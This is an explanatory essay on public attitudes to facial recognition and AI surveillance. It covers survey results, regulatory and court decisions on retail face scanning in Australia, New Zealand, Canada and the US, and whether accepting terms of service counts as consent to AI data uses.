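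Concrete questions have the opposite problem, because whoever writes them chooses the examples. A respondent who pictures officers finding a missing child is not thinking about the thousands of faces the cameras scan for each arrest. The Home Office described its van scenario fairly neutrally, but didn't say how often the system makes mistakes, how many faces it scans or what happens to the faces of people who aren't on the list. Approval might have been lower with that information, or higher if respondents had learned that the police delete unmatched faces.

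### Which uses people accept

Support depends heavily on the place. When the Home Office asked where the police could acceptably use live facial recognition, respondents chose:

| Location | Share calling it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Airports | 81% |
| Riots | 79% |
| Train and bus stations | 70% |
| Protests and demonstrations | 64% |
| Shopping centres and high streets | 61% |
| Public parks | 45% |
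| Schools | 38% |
| Around places of worship | 38% |
| Residential streets | 37% |

Surprisingly, given how much campaigners worry about protests, respondents found live facial recognition slightly more acceptable at a demonstration than in a shopping street. They were perhaps thinking of disorder rather than of marchers who want to stay anonymous. Crime levels also mattered, as 79% thought the technology always or usually acceptable in a high-crime area, but only 36% in a low-crime one.

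Opposition also depends on the seriousness of the crime. In the survey, 8% of respondents said that police should never use live facial recognition to find suspects. When then asked about specific offences, more than half of that group accepted it for murder, and only 30% rejected it for every offence listed. Consistent opponents therefore made up only about 2.4% of the sample (30% of 8%), though listing the worst crimes encouraged people to make exceptions.

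Private operators get less support. In a poll of 2,000 British adults, 81% favoured facial recognition at borders and 73% favoured it for the police, but 54% favoured it for shop security and 47% for schools, according to Tarre's *UK poll finds strong support for facial recognition* (2026). In the Australian survey, 39% of people were comfortable with a shop using face matching to exclude customers for past behaviour, and 35% were uncomfortable. Only 11% were comfortable with a shop recognising customers to recommend products, and 9% with a shopping centre targeting advertisements. Shops would struggle to find public support for using facial recognition for marketing, but opinion on excluding customers is close enough that the details of a scheme could affect support.

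It is less clear whether opposition is growing. Australia has the best evidence, because the OAIC repeats its survey questions. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Australians comfortable with facial recognition for targeted advertising fell from 17% to 9%, but the share comfortable with police use barely changed, from 60% to 57%. The share who call facial recognition one of their biggest privacy risks rose from 27% to 45% over the same period, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Privacy commissioner updates guidance on facial recognition technology in retail spaces*. So people can grow more worried about the technology without becoming much less comfortable with police use of it.

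Big Brother Watch's *Londoners increasingly sceptical of facial recognition technology* (2026) cites an 8% rise in scepticism within a year. A 2022–23 London survey, published on the London Datastore, found 80% to 82% support for using live facial recognition to find serious criminals, wanted people or people at risk. A 2026 poll found 70% support for police facial recognition in London, but its question was broader, so the lower figure doesn't establish that support fell.

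### How the question changes the answer

The ICO's survey contains the clearest example, because the same people answered two questions about whether police should announce their cameras:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Should the police "make people aware of when and where" they will use live facial recognition? | 70% agreed |
| Signs might make the technology less effective, because people "could cover their faces or avoid the area". Which matters more, effectiveness or transparency? | 61% chose effectiveness |

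The two percentages add up to 131, so at least 31% of respondents wanted a warning but gave it up when told that it might lead to poorer results. A campaign group could cite the first answer to demand signs, and a police force could cite the second to justify hidden cameras. The first is probably the better guide to policy at the moment, because the second question required people to choose between signs and results, and the Metropolitan Police made hundreds of arrests at deployments marked with signs.

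The Met has asked at least one loaded question. Computer Weekly published an email in which an officer told residents about the technology's successes against violent men, mentioned no drawbacks, and asked, "Is this something that you think is a good idea, and would support?" Replies to such an email are weak evidence of what residents would think after hearing both sides.

Sponsors also choose which questions to ask and which answers to publicise. Face Int, a facial recognition company, commissioned the poll that Tarre reported and, to its credit, also asked about fears. GB News' *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* reports that 57% of people in Face Int's polling saw the technology as a step towards a surveillance state, while 54% agreed that innocent people should not worry about police using it. A newspaper could base a headline on either result, though at least 11% of respondents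 must have agreed with both statements.

The Australian Retail Council, which represents shops, announced that 86% of voters thought facial recognition would help police identify and prosecute offenders, according to Biometric Update's *Australian Retail Council says shoppers in favor of facial recognition*. People can believe this and still not want the cameras in shops. When the regulator asked Australians how they would feel about shops using their biometric information, the figure was 39%.

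Campaign groups can overstate results as well. Liberty's *Britons say Government getting it wrong on privacy* (2026) reports that more than four in ten people wanted police to use facial recognition only once laws were in place. Liberty then called for a halt until there are safeguards and said the public wants this too, but its own announcement describes the public as divided.

### What people know about the rules

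Many respondents are judging a system they know little about. In the Home Office survey, 25% had heard "a lot" or "a fair amount" about police facial recognition, and 11% had never heard of it. In the ICO's survey, 48% thought the rules for police use were appropriate, and another 38% neither agreed nor disagreed. Most respondents (91%) thought all forces should follow the same rules, and 42% believed they do. In the focus groups, people often assumed regulation existed but couldn't describe it.

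Some support may therefore depend on protections that people wrongly believe they have, as campaigners rightly point out. But ignorance also produces opposition. Some people in the ICO's focus groups thought that live cameras stored pictures of innocent passers-by, which police say they delete. After being told when officers may scan a face with a phone, 52% of respondents to the ICO's survey felt more comfortable and 7% felt less comfortable. The explanation consisted of restrictions on the police, so it was likely to reassure people. A fair test would also cover false matches and the lack of a dedicated statute.

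### Opposing a system, limiting it and wanting to be asked

People who want safeguards can easily be counted as either supporters or opponents of facial recognition. In 2019 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, surveyed 4,109 adults. According to Identity Week's *UK group calls for halt to face recognition projects*, 29% were uncomfortable with police using facial recognition in any circumstances, 55% wanted the government to restrict police use, and 46% wanted a right to opt out. The Home Office cites the same survey as evidence that about 70% of people support facial recognition in criminal investigations. These findings are compatible, because someone may want the police to have facial recognition but also want Parliament to restrict it and want to opt out.

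In recent surveys, between 11% and 17% of people in England and Wales oppose police facial recognition or the new vans. In Face Int's poll, 53% of British adults want to confine the technology to cases with a clear public benefit and strong safeguards. In London, 72% want the public to have a say in how it is used, according to Jaffer's *Londoners wary of Live Facial Recognition rollout*, even though 70% support police use.

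Wanting "a say" is different from wanting to give consent. Police could meet most of the public's demands for a voice through public consultation, without asking passers-by for permission. The 70% in the ICO's survey who want police to announce deployments are asking only for notice. Of the British questions, only the 2019 one about opting out came close to measuring whether people think individuals should be able to refuse, and nearly half said yes.

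Australians answered more direct questions about consent, though these covered personal data in general, not cameras. Sixty-eight percent said that offering consent or an opt-in can make data collection acceptable, and the same share said that consent rarely or never feels like a genuine choice. Many people evidently value consent in principle but distrust the form companies offer.

American surveys show more opposition to some police technology, at least where it records everyone. In an undated National Policing Institute survey of 1,435 adults, 54.4% opposed police number-plate readers in their community and 34.6% supported them. A 2026 CivicScience poll found that, among people with an opinion, 52% wanted police to supply a case number for every plate search and 43% wanted to cancel the contracts. This level of support for cancellation may help explain why campaigns against the readers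 have succeeded in some cities.

Opinion was more favourable in a survey of Americans about AI cameras, which LiveView Technologies, a camera company, commissioned from The Harris Poll (*Three-Quarters of Americans Want ‘On/Off’ Switch for AI Surveillance*, Security Sales & Integration, 2026). TechBuzz News (2026) reports that 60% supported AI cameras that detect suspicious behaviour in public, and 79% accepted businesses matching faces against a list of known violent offenders. Only 12% said that AI should never be used for safety in public spaces. Yet 63% worried that facial recognition could monitor them for attending a protest or a public meeting. In Britain, 64% accepted police facial recognition at protests. Besides covering different countries, the two surveys asked different questions, as the American one asked respondents about being monitored themselves.

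### Defaced posters, burned cars and petitions

In September 2025 a start-up called Friend ran advertisements in the New York subway for a pendant that listens to its wearer's surroundings and comments by text message. The trade magazine Adweek reported that the company had bought more than 11,000 posters in subway cars and 1,000 on platforms, for over $1 million. People soon began writing on the posters, some calling the pendant surveillance and others telling readers to make real friends.

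No one has reliably counted the defaced posters or the people who defaced them, and one person can deface dozens in an evening. Friend's founder, Avi Schiffmann, also told Adweek that he had left white space on the posters so that New Yorkers, who he thought hated AI, would comment. The graffiti shows that some people disliked the product intensely, and some of them wrote why. Many of their reasons concerned loneliness and would apply equally to a chatbot that didn't record bystanders.

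Attacks on driverless cars have an even wider range of motives. In 2023 activists in San Francisco disabled cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, to protest against letting companies test them on the city's streets. In February 2024 a crowd there burned a Waymo car during Lunar New Year celebrations, with no obvious demand. Protesters in Los Angeles burned several more in June 2025, during demonstrations against immigration raids. Some may have objected to the cars' cameras, since the city's police had published footage from a Waymo two months earlier, but others may have attacked the cars only because they were expensive and empty. Trade unions have also held rallies against driverless cars, largely to protect drivers' jobs.

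These attacks are rare compared with the number of journeys. Waymo reported about 14 million rides in 2025, so even 500 serious attacks that year would have meant one for every 28,000 rides. But the rarity of attacks doesn't show that the public is content, because most people who distrust the cars will never attack one. In a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, about six in ten drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and only 13% said they would trust one. The survey question was about riding in the cars, so it doesn't measure how many people object to sharing a street with them.

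Demands are clearer in petitions. In late 2025, a Chicago resident started one calling on the city to pause the delivery robots on its pavements and release safety and accessibility data, so some signatories may have been willing to accept robots that passed a proper review. The petition gathered well over a thousand signatures. People can sign online petitions from anywhere, but if only about 1,000 Chicago residents signed, they made up less than 0.1% of the city's population.

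Even when few people object, they may have a strong case. Toronto's council banned delivery robots from pavements in 2021 after disability advocates warned that the machines could obstruct or injure people who are blind or use wheelchairs. A citywide poll would have given those residents little weight, because most respondents can step around a robot.

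## Does entering a shop with a warning sign count as consent?

Entering a shop with a warning sign usually doesn't count as consent. People may miss the sign or learn too little from it, and they go in because they need groceries or hardware. Privacy regulators in Canada and Australia have rejected the claim that visitors consented to face scanning when they entered. But an Australian tribunal and New Zealand's privacy commissioner have let shops scan faces because the law in both countries sometimes allows it without consent. In those cases, the evidence about crime mattered much more than the sign.

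### Testing the operator's argument

A shop that relies on its sign argues, roughly, that the customer agreed because she could read the notice at the door and came in. Other conditions of entry seem to work this way. A shop can require shoes or ban dogs without asking anyone to sign a form. The Canadian mall owner Cadillac Fairview put its notice about video recording on the same door sticker as its rule about shirts and shoes.

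But a shop owner doesn't need anyone's consent to require shoes, because that rule only decides who may come in. Privacy law separately protects data about a customer's face, so the owner's right to set conditions of entry doesn't show that the customer has agreed to a scan. Walking in would count as agreement only if it met the tests for valid consent, and it has difficulty meeting each of them.

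A shopper may never have seen a sign. Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, found in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited* (2025) that Kmart, a discount chain, had probably scanned customers' faces in five stores before it put up any notice, in one of them for about 15 months. At the hardware chain Bunnings, signs were unclear and sometimes missing, according to Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*. The scanning became news only in 2022, when the consumer group CHOICE reported on it and prompted the official investigations. About three-quarters of the people CHOICE surveyed that year did not know that shops used facial recognition.

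Customers who do see a sign may learn little from it. Kmart's sign read, "This store has 24-hour CCTV coverage, which includes facial recognition technology." Kind held that customers also needed to know why Kmart was collecting their data, what would happen if it could not collect it, and where to find out how to access and correct it. Asking an employee would not have helped, because a staff guide forbade employees to discuss the technology with customers. Kind thought a reasonable person could have understood the system if Kmart had explained it.

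Even a customer who has read a perfect sign can only accept the scan or leave. That is a real choice if a similar shop nearby has no such cameras, but hardly one in a small town with a single large hardware store, and customers everywhere have fewer alternatives as more chains install the technology. The EDPB considers consent to biometric checks freely given only if the operator offers an alternative, according to Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms. A shop could open a second entrance without cameras, but shoplifters would use it, so a system for catching thieves can't rely on consent.

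Withdrawing consent is also hard, because Kmart's software took only a second or two to turn a face into data. A customer who changed her mind at the door was too late to avoid the scan. She could in principle ask a shop that keeps the data to find and delete hers, but if the shop deletes it immediately, withdrawing consent has no effect. Immediate deletion is much better for her privacy, but it still doesn't let her choose whether to be scanned.

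The EDPB's guidelines on video devices likewise do not count walking into a marked area as consent in itself, even if people must pass through a particular gate to enter it. According to the law firm Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Data Processing Through Video Devices*, the EDPB also wants people to be able to read the full privacy information without entering the monitored area. A camera aimed at the doorway makes that harder, since it may film customers while they are still reading the notice on the door.

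Entering a shop is also poor evidence of what customers want. More than a third of people in the Australian regulator's survey were uncomfortable with shops using face matching to exclude customers, and it is unlikely that all of them avoid the shops that do it.

### New York's signs

New York City requires a sign but not consent, so it is a fair test of how much a sign achieves. Since July 2021, shops, restaurants and entertainment venues that collect customers' biometric data have had to post a clear notice at every customer entrance. They may not sell the data or profit from sharing it. A customer can sue for $500 over a missing sign, but only after giving the business 30 days to put one up. Illinois requires written consent. Some New York politicians want to ban biometric scanning in these businesses altogether.

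In January 2026, shoppers at the supermarket chain Wegmans noticed signs in its Manhattan and Brooklyn stores about the collection of face, eye and voice data. Wegmans replied that it collected only facial data, in a small fraction of its stores, to identify people it had previously flagged for misconduct. A shopper who read the sign would therefore have been misled about what the store was collecting. Consent has to be specific, and people can't give specific consent to a list of things a store might do, even if broad wording is convenient for a business that may add other scans later.

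In 2022 Madison Square Garden Entertainment used facial recognition to keep lawyers out of its venues if their firms were suing it. That November the system identified Kelly Conlon at Radio City Music Hall, where she was taking her daughter's Girl Scout troop to the Christmas show. Guards made her leave because her firm was involved in a lawsuit against a restaurant the company owned, though she was not working on the case.

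A sign at Radio City described facial recognition as a security measure to keep guests and employees safe. Reading it would not have told Conlon that the company was also using it to look for lawyers. She had a ticket and a group of children with her, so it would have been hard to turn back at the door.

Customers later sued the company under the city's law, arguing that it profited from their data by discouraging lawsuits. A federal judge dismissed that claim in 2024 because the law restricts trade in biometric data, not a company's own use of it to keep people out. A New York business can therefore post the right sign, scan everyone and exclude anyone it likes without breaking this law. The sign is still useful because it warns customers, and reporters would have had more trouble finding out about Wegmans without it.

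### A mall map and a pharmacy watchlist

Regulators elsewhere have looked more closely at the scanning itself. These are the leading decisions:

| Operator and sites | Purpose | Number scanned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadillac Fairview, 12 Canadian malls, 2018 | Estimating visitors' age and gender | 5,061,324 face templates, from an unknown number of people | No valid consent (2020) |
| Rite Aid, hundreds of American pharmacies, 2012 to 2020 | Spotting suspected shoplifters | Unknown | Five-year ban, by settlement (2023) |
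| Bunnings, 63 Australian stores, 2018 to 2021 | Spotting people linked to crime or violence | Hundreds of thousands of people | Unlawful (2024); scanning lawful but notice inadequate (2026) |
| Kmart, 28 Australian stores, 2020 to 2022 | Detecting refund fraud | At least tens of thousands of people | Unlawful (2025) |
| Foodstuffs North Island, 25 New Zealand supermarkets, 2024 | Spotting repeat offenders | Over 225.9 million scans, including repeats | Lawful (2025) |

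Only the Canadian case was decided on consent. Cadillac Fairview hid cameras behind the glass of the touch-screen maps in its malls. When a visitor looked up a shop, software captured her face for a few milliseconds, converted it into numbers and estimated her age and gender. The public found out after someone photographed a faulty screen showing the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer" and posted the picture on Reddit.

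The company said it collected no personal information, because it deleted the images immediately and never tried to identify anyone. Federal and provincial investigators rejected this argument in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020). They found the five million templates on a contractor's server, and the contractor could not explain why it had kept them. One person could account for several templates, so the number of shoppers may be lower.

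Cadillac Fairview also argued that its privacy policy and door stickers covered any consent it needed. But the stickers mentioned recording only for "safety and security". The relevant passage came about 2,300 words into the 5,000-word policy, and when investigators asked for a copy at a mall's service desk, the employee seemed confused. The investigators concluded that the company should have obtained express consent before capturing a face. They suggested asking for consent on the map's screen and letting visitors who declined still use the map.

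Asking shoppers for consent would have been easy because they use a map one or two at a time, they are already touching a screen, and the mall loses only some marketing data if they refuse. The company disputed the findings but had already switched the software off. It deleted the templates except where it had legal reasons to keep data, but it would not promise to ask for express consent if it started using such software again.

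The case against Rite Aid concerned harm to people whom its facial recognition system misidentified. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, announced its settlement with the pharmacy chain in *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023). It alleged that Rite Aid had used the system without telling customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rite Aid Banned From AI Facial Recognition by FTC After Misuse* (2023). Progressive Grocer reports that the watchlist contained tens of thousands of images, many of them poor-quality shots from security cameras and employees' phones, and that the system produced thousands of false matches. Women and people of colour were particularly likely to be falsely matched. Employees followed customers around stores and sometimes humiliated them, and in one case, according to the complaint, they searched an 11-year-old girl.

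No general US federal law required Rite Aid to get consent, so the FTC charged that it failed to take reasonable precautions against harm. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and agreed to conditions for future biometric systems, including clear notice to customers. The central charge would have been just as strong with a large sign on every door, because a sign doesn't stop the software from mistaking a customer for a thief. The ban lost most of its practical effect when Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025.

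### Why Kmart lost and Bunnings mostly won

Australian law requires consent to collect biometric data unless an exception applies. Kmart relied on an exception for companies that suspect unlawful activity and reasonably believe they need the data to take appropriate action. Kind dealt with consent in one paragraph, finding that Kmart had not asked for it and that its signs did not establish implied consent. She then spent about 80 paragraphs on the exception, mostly on whether Kmart could reasonably have thought the scanning necessary. She took "necessary" to mean more than helpful or convenient, but less than indispensable.

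Kmart wanted to stop people from claiming refunds for goods they had never bought. Its cameras captured every customer at the entrance and captured those who went to the returns counter again there. If a refund looked suspicious, staff could use the match between the two images to pull up footage of the customer arriving, presumably to check whether they had brought the item in. Kmart's stores also shared a watchlist of people the company suspected of refund fraud.

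Kind accepted that the fraud was real and that the manager responsible sincerely believed in the system. But the system could detect only some kinds of fraud, and the amount it prevented was small compared with the estimated losses and tiny compared with annual revenue of A$9.2 billion. Kmart could have put the returns counter at the entrance, tagged its goods electronically or insisted on receipts. Kmart argued that only equally effective measures counted as alternatives. Kind disagreed, because shops normally combine several security measures. She also found no evidence that Kmart had properly assessed the alternatives before it began scanning.

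Kind also objected that Kmart had scanned everyone to catch a few. She conservatively estimated that it had scanned tens of thousands of people, which is probably far too low. The system ran for at least seven months in each of the 28 stores, so even 500 visits a day per store would have meant nearly three million visits. Kind ordered Kmart not to resume the practice, to apologise and to publish an explanation. Kmart applied to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can replace a regulator's decision with its own. The tribunal paused the case until it had ruled on Bunnings.

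Bunnings, which has the same parent company as Kmart, scanned customers for a different reason. It was looking for people it linked to theft, violence or threats. It deleted everyone else's data in an average of 4.17 milliseconds, according to the law firm Mallesons in *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*. In 2024 Kind found that customers had not consented, that Bunnings had not informed them properly and that scanning them all was disproportionate. In February 2026 the tribunal ruled that Bunnings was entitled to scan them, but upheld most of Kind's other findings.

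The tribunal decided that Bunnings didn't need customers' consent because an exception applied, not that they had consented by walking in. The OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* summarises the tribunal's reasons. Bunnings had a serious problem with repeat offenders, and its large stores were hard to protect and full of axes, drills and other potential weapons. The company also kept little data and secured it well. The tribunal agreed with Kind that the scanning was "a significant intrusion", but thought the danger to staff and customers justified it.

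If the case had depended on consent, Bunnings would have lost, however much violence there was in its stores. Under a test of necessity, it could win with evidence of crime. The tribunal still had to weigh customers' privacy against that evidence, but Bunnings did not need their agreement. This is probably the right way to judge a security system, since people on a watchlist will never agree to it. But it also means that the company and the tribunal decide for customers, and a customer who objects cannot veto the system.

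The sign still has a legal purpose, because an Australian shop that can lawfully scan people without their consent can still break the law by not telling them. According to the OAIC, the tribunal upheld the finding that Bunnings had broken the rules on notice, and said the company should have carried out a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment.

Kmart would find it harder to make the same argument. Its main target was refund fraud, and it kept images of every customer long enough for staff to look them up later. Kmart said some of the fraudsters were violent, but Kind saw the system as a tool against fraud. She described the Bunnings ruling as "a useful case study, rather than a green light", and her office updated its guidance for shops in August 2026. Critics at Monash University fear a free-for-all. That seems too strong given how heavily the ruling relied on violence and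 rapid deletion, though other retailers with violent customers will certainly cite it.

### The evidence on theft and violence

If necessity is the test, the case for facial recognition depends largely on whether it makes shops safer. Retailers say a small group of people cause much of the trouble, and staff who know one of them has arrived can call for help or keep their distance. Bunnings' managing director, Mike Schneider, has said the same group of people cause about 70% of incidents in its stores. Julian Benefield, general counsel of the supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island, told RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that its employees "continue to be assaulted, threatened and verbally abused".

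In 2024, Kmart began asking for proof of purchase for change-of-mind returns, partly to reduce fraud without facial recognition. A manager said that customers then became aggressive much more often, which is a drawback of one of the alternatives Kind recommended. Kind replied that refusing a refund can start an argument whatever the method, including a face match, and that with a returns counter outside the shop, staff would have to refuse fewer people.

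These accounts show that the problem is serious, but they don't measure how much the cameras reduce it. The best evidence comes from Foodstuffs, which tested live facial recognition in 25 supermarkets between February and September 2024. Independent evaluators compared these supermarkets with stores without the system and estimated that it reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%. That is a useful reduction for the people working there, though it leaves most of the harm in place. The comparison makes the figure more informative than a before-and-after count, but it is still an estimate from a single trial. Foodstuffs had also publicised the trial, which may itself have kept some offenders away.

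Michael Webster, New Zealand's privacy commissioner, ran an inquiry alongside Foodstuffs' supermarket trial of facial recognition and found the trial lawful (Office of the Privacy Commissioner, *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*). The Privacy Act does not generally require consent to collect personal information. A business must need the information for a lawful purpose and must not collect it in an unfair or unreasonably intrusive way. Webster therefore asked whether the trial's benefits justified the intrusion on privacy and whether Foodstuffs had done enough to limit it.

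Foodstuffs' system made more than 225.9 million scans, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. New Zealand has only about 5.3 million people, so the system must have scanned many of them repeatedly. The scans produced 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208. Webster considered the intrusion high but thought the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level, according to the law firm Simpson Grierson's *Facing the future*. Foodstuffs deleted almost all the images within a minute, banned their use for training software, and required two trained employees to check each match.

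Those checks did not always work. In April 2024, staff at a supermarket in Rotorua mistook Te Ani Solomon, a Māori woman, for a thief the store had banned. Foodstuffs blamed human error. Webster remained concerned about bias against Māori and Pacific people. The trial's overall result could easily conceal such bias, because the 16% reduction in harm is an average across stores and a false match harms an individual shopper.

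A retailer can get a court order against a known offender without scanning everyone else. The supermarket chain Woolworths obtained 14 orders in the Australian Capital Territory and says they reduced reoffending by 99%, according to an OAIC briefing. That figure is the company's own and covers very few people. Staff also have to recognise someone to enforce an order, which is easier in a small shop than in a warehouse with several entrances. But if a handful of people cause most of the trouble, as Bunnings says, a retailer should at least try such orders before it scans hundreds of thousands of customers. Britain's planned code for businesses could require this.

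Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers' faces across Australia* (2026) reports that Bunnings is going ahead with a national rollout of facial recognition, despite privacy experts' warnings that it sets a dangerous precedent. The rollout will begin in South Australia in early 2027, according to iTnews' *Bunnings to deploy facial recognition from early 2027*. Because it is gradual, Bunnings could compare violence in the first stores with violence in stores that don't have the cameras yet, and publish the results before expanding to the rest.

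## Do people agree to AI uses when they accept terms of service?

People who accept an AI company's terms of service often make a binding contract, at least in the United States, but few know what is in it. American courts look at whether the company showed its terms clearly and whether the user did something to accept them. They don't require the user to have read the terms. In the best study of real shoppers, only one or two in every 1,000 opened them. In Europe, accepting a contract does not count as consent to the use of personal data, so a company needs either separate consent or another legal basis.

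### Three forms of acceptance

American lawyers name the ways of accepting online terms after shrinkwrap, the plastic around boxed software. Buyers who tore open the plastic supposedly accepted the licence inside.

| Form | What the user does | How American courts usually respond |
|---|---|---|
| Clickwrap | Ticks a box or clicks a button marked "I agree" | They enforce the terms |
| Sign-in wrap | Signs up or continues, near a line stating that this means agreement | It depends on the design of the screen |
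| Browsewrap | Uses a site that has a link to its terms somewhere on the page | They refuse, unless the user knew or clearly should have known about the terms |

Some sites use scrollwrap, a stricter version of clickwrap in which the "I agree" button appears only after the user scrolls through the whole text.

In 2025, people who opened ChatGPT without logging in saw a notice saying that by messaging the chatbot, they agreed to OpenAI's terms and had read its privacy policy. This resembles a sign-in wrap, except that visitors accept the contract by sending their first message rather than by signing in. They also declare that they have read a privacy policy they have probably never opened.

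### How American courts test acceptance

In most of the court cases, customers sue a company, and the company replies that its terms require arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a lawsuit. A judge then has to decide whether the customers accepted those terms.

The leading early case is *Specht v. Netscape Communications Corp* (2002), in which several people claimed that Netscape's free program SmartDownload secretly reported to the company which files they downloaded. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, refused to send them to arbitration under the program's licence. The only mention of the licence was further down the page than the "Download" button, so users could click without ever seeing it. The judges held that a reasonably careful person would not have known about the licence, and that downloading a free program did not clearly show agreement to it.

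The same people had also installed Netscape's browser, which would not run until they clicked "Yes" under the text of its licence. The court treated that click as express agreement. The click didn't help Netscape, because the browser's licence did not mention SmartDownload.

Twenty years later the federal appeals court for California and other western states set out the test that it still uses, in the Ninth Circuit's *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022). Unless the company can prove that a user actually knew about the terms, it has to show two things:

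1. The website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms.
2. The user took some action, such as clicking a button, that unambiguously showed her agreement.

The websites in that case offered free samples and gift cards to collect people's contact details, which marketers allegedly used to call and text hundreds of thousands of people. Two lines of tiny grey text above a large green "Continue" button read, "I understand and agree to the Terms & Conditions". The court found the text barely legible and the links hard to recognise. The websites also did not tell users that clicking "Continue" would count as agreement. The judges noted that one more sentence could have fixed this second problem.

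The companies also argued that the grey text specifically mentioned arbitration. The Ninth Circuit thought this irrelevant, because the issue was whether the users had accepted any of the terms. The same logic can work against users who click a properly designed button, because they accept the whole document. A clause about AI training deep inside it can be as binding as the price. Valid consent under European law has to be specific, and accepting a whole document with one click is close to the opposite.

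The Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025) applied the test very strictly. Katherine Chabolla had bought a trial subscription to ClassPass, which sells access to gyms, in January 2020. She sued when the company resumed its monthly charges after pandemic closures. On her way to paying she had passed three screens with links to the terms, and two of the three judges found fault with every one:

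- Where she entered her email address, the notice was below a separate button for signing up with Facebook, so a person using email had little reason to look there.
- Where she entered her name, the notice said that "signing up" meant agreement, but the only button read "Continue".
- Where she paid, the notice read "I agree to the Terms of Use", but the button read "Redeem now" and nothing connected the two.

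Judge Jay Bybee dissented. He thought Chabolla had agreed to the terms because she had seen three notices, clicked three times and typed in her card number. He also warned that small differences between websites would now produce opposite results in court.

Later rulings soon proved him right. In April 2025 the same court rejected the sign-up screen of JustAnswer, an online advice service, though one judge urged his colleagues to rethink their approach, according to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*. Another firm's article, Frankfurt Kurnit's *Circuit Courts Provide Contrasting Perspectives on the Enforceability of Sign-In Wrap Agreements* (2025), contrasts these rulings with one from the Fourth Circuit, which enforced the terms of the streaming service CuriosityStream. In April 2026 a trial judge in California enforced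 ClassPass's terms against a different customer, who had used similar screens. His reasons included a heading that read "Sign up" and her use of Facebook to log in.

A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?* (2026), notes that her first screen also had a mismatch, because the notice referred to signing up with Facebook while the button was labeled "Continue with Facebook". The post's best criticism is that judges keep deciding what a reasonable user would notice without citing evidence of what users do notice. Researchers could test what users notice with a few hundred volunteers in an afternoon.

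Stricter rulings will probably push companies towards "I agree" boxes, as Bybee predicted. These boxes would make it easier to prove that people accepted the terms, but would do little to make them aware of what the terms contain.

American law sometimes distinguishes between accepting a contract and consenting to data collection. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), the Ninth Circuit revived a lawsuit by Chrome users because the trial judge had not properly asked whether a reasonable user who read Google's disclosures would understand that she was consenting to that particular collection. A vague clause might therefore fail as a defence to a privacy claim. But if the same document contains a valid arbitration clause, a private arbitrator will usually decide the claim instead of a court.

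### Why a contract is not consent in Europe

Under the GDPR, a person can accept a contract but refuse consent to data use. According to the EDPB's guidelines, a request for consent has to be separate from the general terms, so one click cannot cover both.

The *Orange Romania* case concerned a phone company's paper contracts, which stated that customers had agreed to let it keep copies of their identity documents. Sales staff had ticked the relevant box before customers signed, and anyone who objected had to fill in an extra form. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that a signed contract of this kind did not prove consent. An American court applying the *Berman* test might well have found that customers had agreed, since they had the contract in front of them and signed it.

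A company can use some data without consent when its contract with the user requires it. For example, a chatbot has to process a question to answer it. But in a 2023 case about Meta's personalised advertising, the Court of Justice held that this legal basis covers only processing that is objectively indispensable to the service. A company would find it hard to justify training a later model on the conversation this way, because the user already has her answer.

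Companies can still rely on legitimate interests, as several have done when changing their terms to allow AI training. A company may therefore train on a European user's data without her agreement, but it cannot legally claim that she consented.

### How many people read the terms

Reading everything would take more time than most people have. In 2008, McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, measured the policies of 75 popular websites. The median was 2,514 words, or about 10 minutes at 250 words a minute. They estimated that an average American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year, which gives:

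1,462 policies × 10 minutes = 14,620 minutes, or about 244 hours a year.

The estimate of 244 hours a year is about 40 minutes a day, more than half the time people then spent online. The paper's conclusion gives about 201 hours without explaining the difference, but 244 follows from the paper's inputs. McDonald and Cranor valued the time at $781 billion a year for the whole country, where online advertising was then worth about $21 billion.

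The number of sites is the weakest part of the estimate. Nobody had counted annual visits, so the researchers multiplied monthly figures by 12 and took off roughly 30% for repeat visits. Many sites also share a policy. Even if the true number were half as large, reading would take about three working weeks a year. The researchers also timed volunteers looking for one basic fact in a policy, and from this they estimated that skimming would take 154 hours a year.

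Most people don't read the terms they accept. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part. This is the strongest evidence available because the researchers recorded what shoppers did instead of asking them. However, the study is old, and people may be less interested in software licences than in terms about their private conversations.

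In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fake social network presented as real. A quick-join button let participants skip the privacy policy, and 74% did. Everyone then had to go through the terms of service, which would have taken about 16 minutes to read. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, and half spent 14 seconds or less.

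One clause in the terms required users to give up their first-born child as payment, and another covered sharing data with the National Security Agency and employers. About 93% of the volunteers agreed to the terms, and 98% missed these clauses. The terms were 4,316 words long, according to IBTimes UK, so an average reader could have read about 5% of them in 51 seconds.

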